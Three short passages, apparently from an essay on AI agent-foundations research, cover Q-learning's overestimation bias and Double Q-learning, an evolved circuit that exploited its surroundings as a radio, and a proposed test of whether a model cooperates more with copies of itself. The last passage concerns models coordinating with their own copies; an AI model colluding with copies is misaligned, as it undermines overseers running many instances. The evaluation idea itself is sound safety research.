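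The reviewer who wanted more practical research gave an example that fits this reply. Q-learning, a way of training systems by reward, estimates the value of each action and assumes that the action with the highest estimate will follow, which makes it too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is too high by 1 or too low by 1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning selects the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another, so the average error here is 0. The concept of a bias from choosing the maximum explains the fault and applies to neural networks as well as simple tables. The reviewer argued that this insight came from studying a real algorithm, which is a fair criticism of research that never studies one.

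Some problems of embedded agency have already appeared in systems without any explicit logic. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to try to evolve an electronic oscillator. The resulting circuit instead used tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. In a simulation with no neighbouring computers, the same algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. Anyone who assumed a fixed boundary between the circuit and its surroundings would have wrongly looked for the explanation inside the circuit.

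Evaluating models on the decision puzzles is harder because the puzzles have no agreed answers. An evaluator can measure how often a model cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it plays a copy of itself and when it plays a different model. The difference would indicate whether the model's choice depends on facing a copy, which could matter to anyone who runs many copies at once. The test would not settle whether cooperating is rational, but an evaluator could run it without a theory that does.
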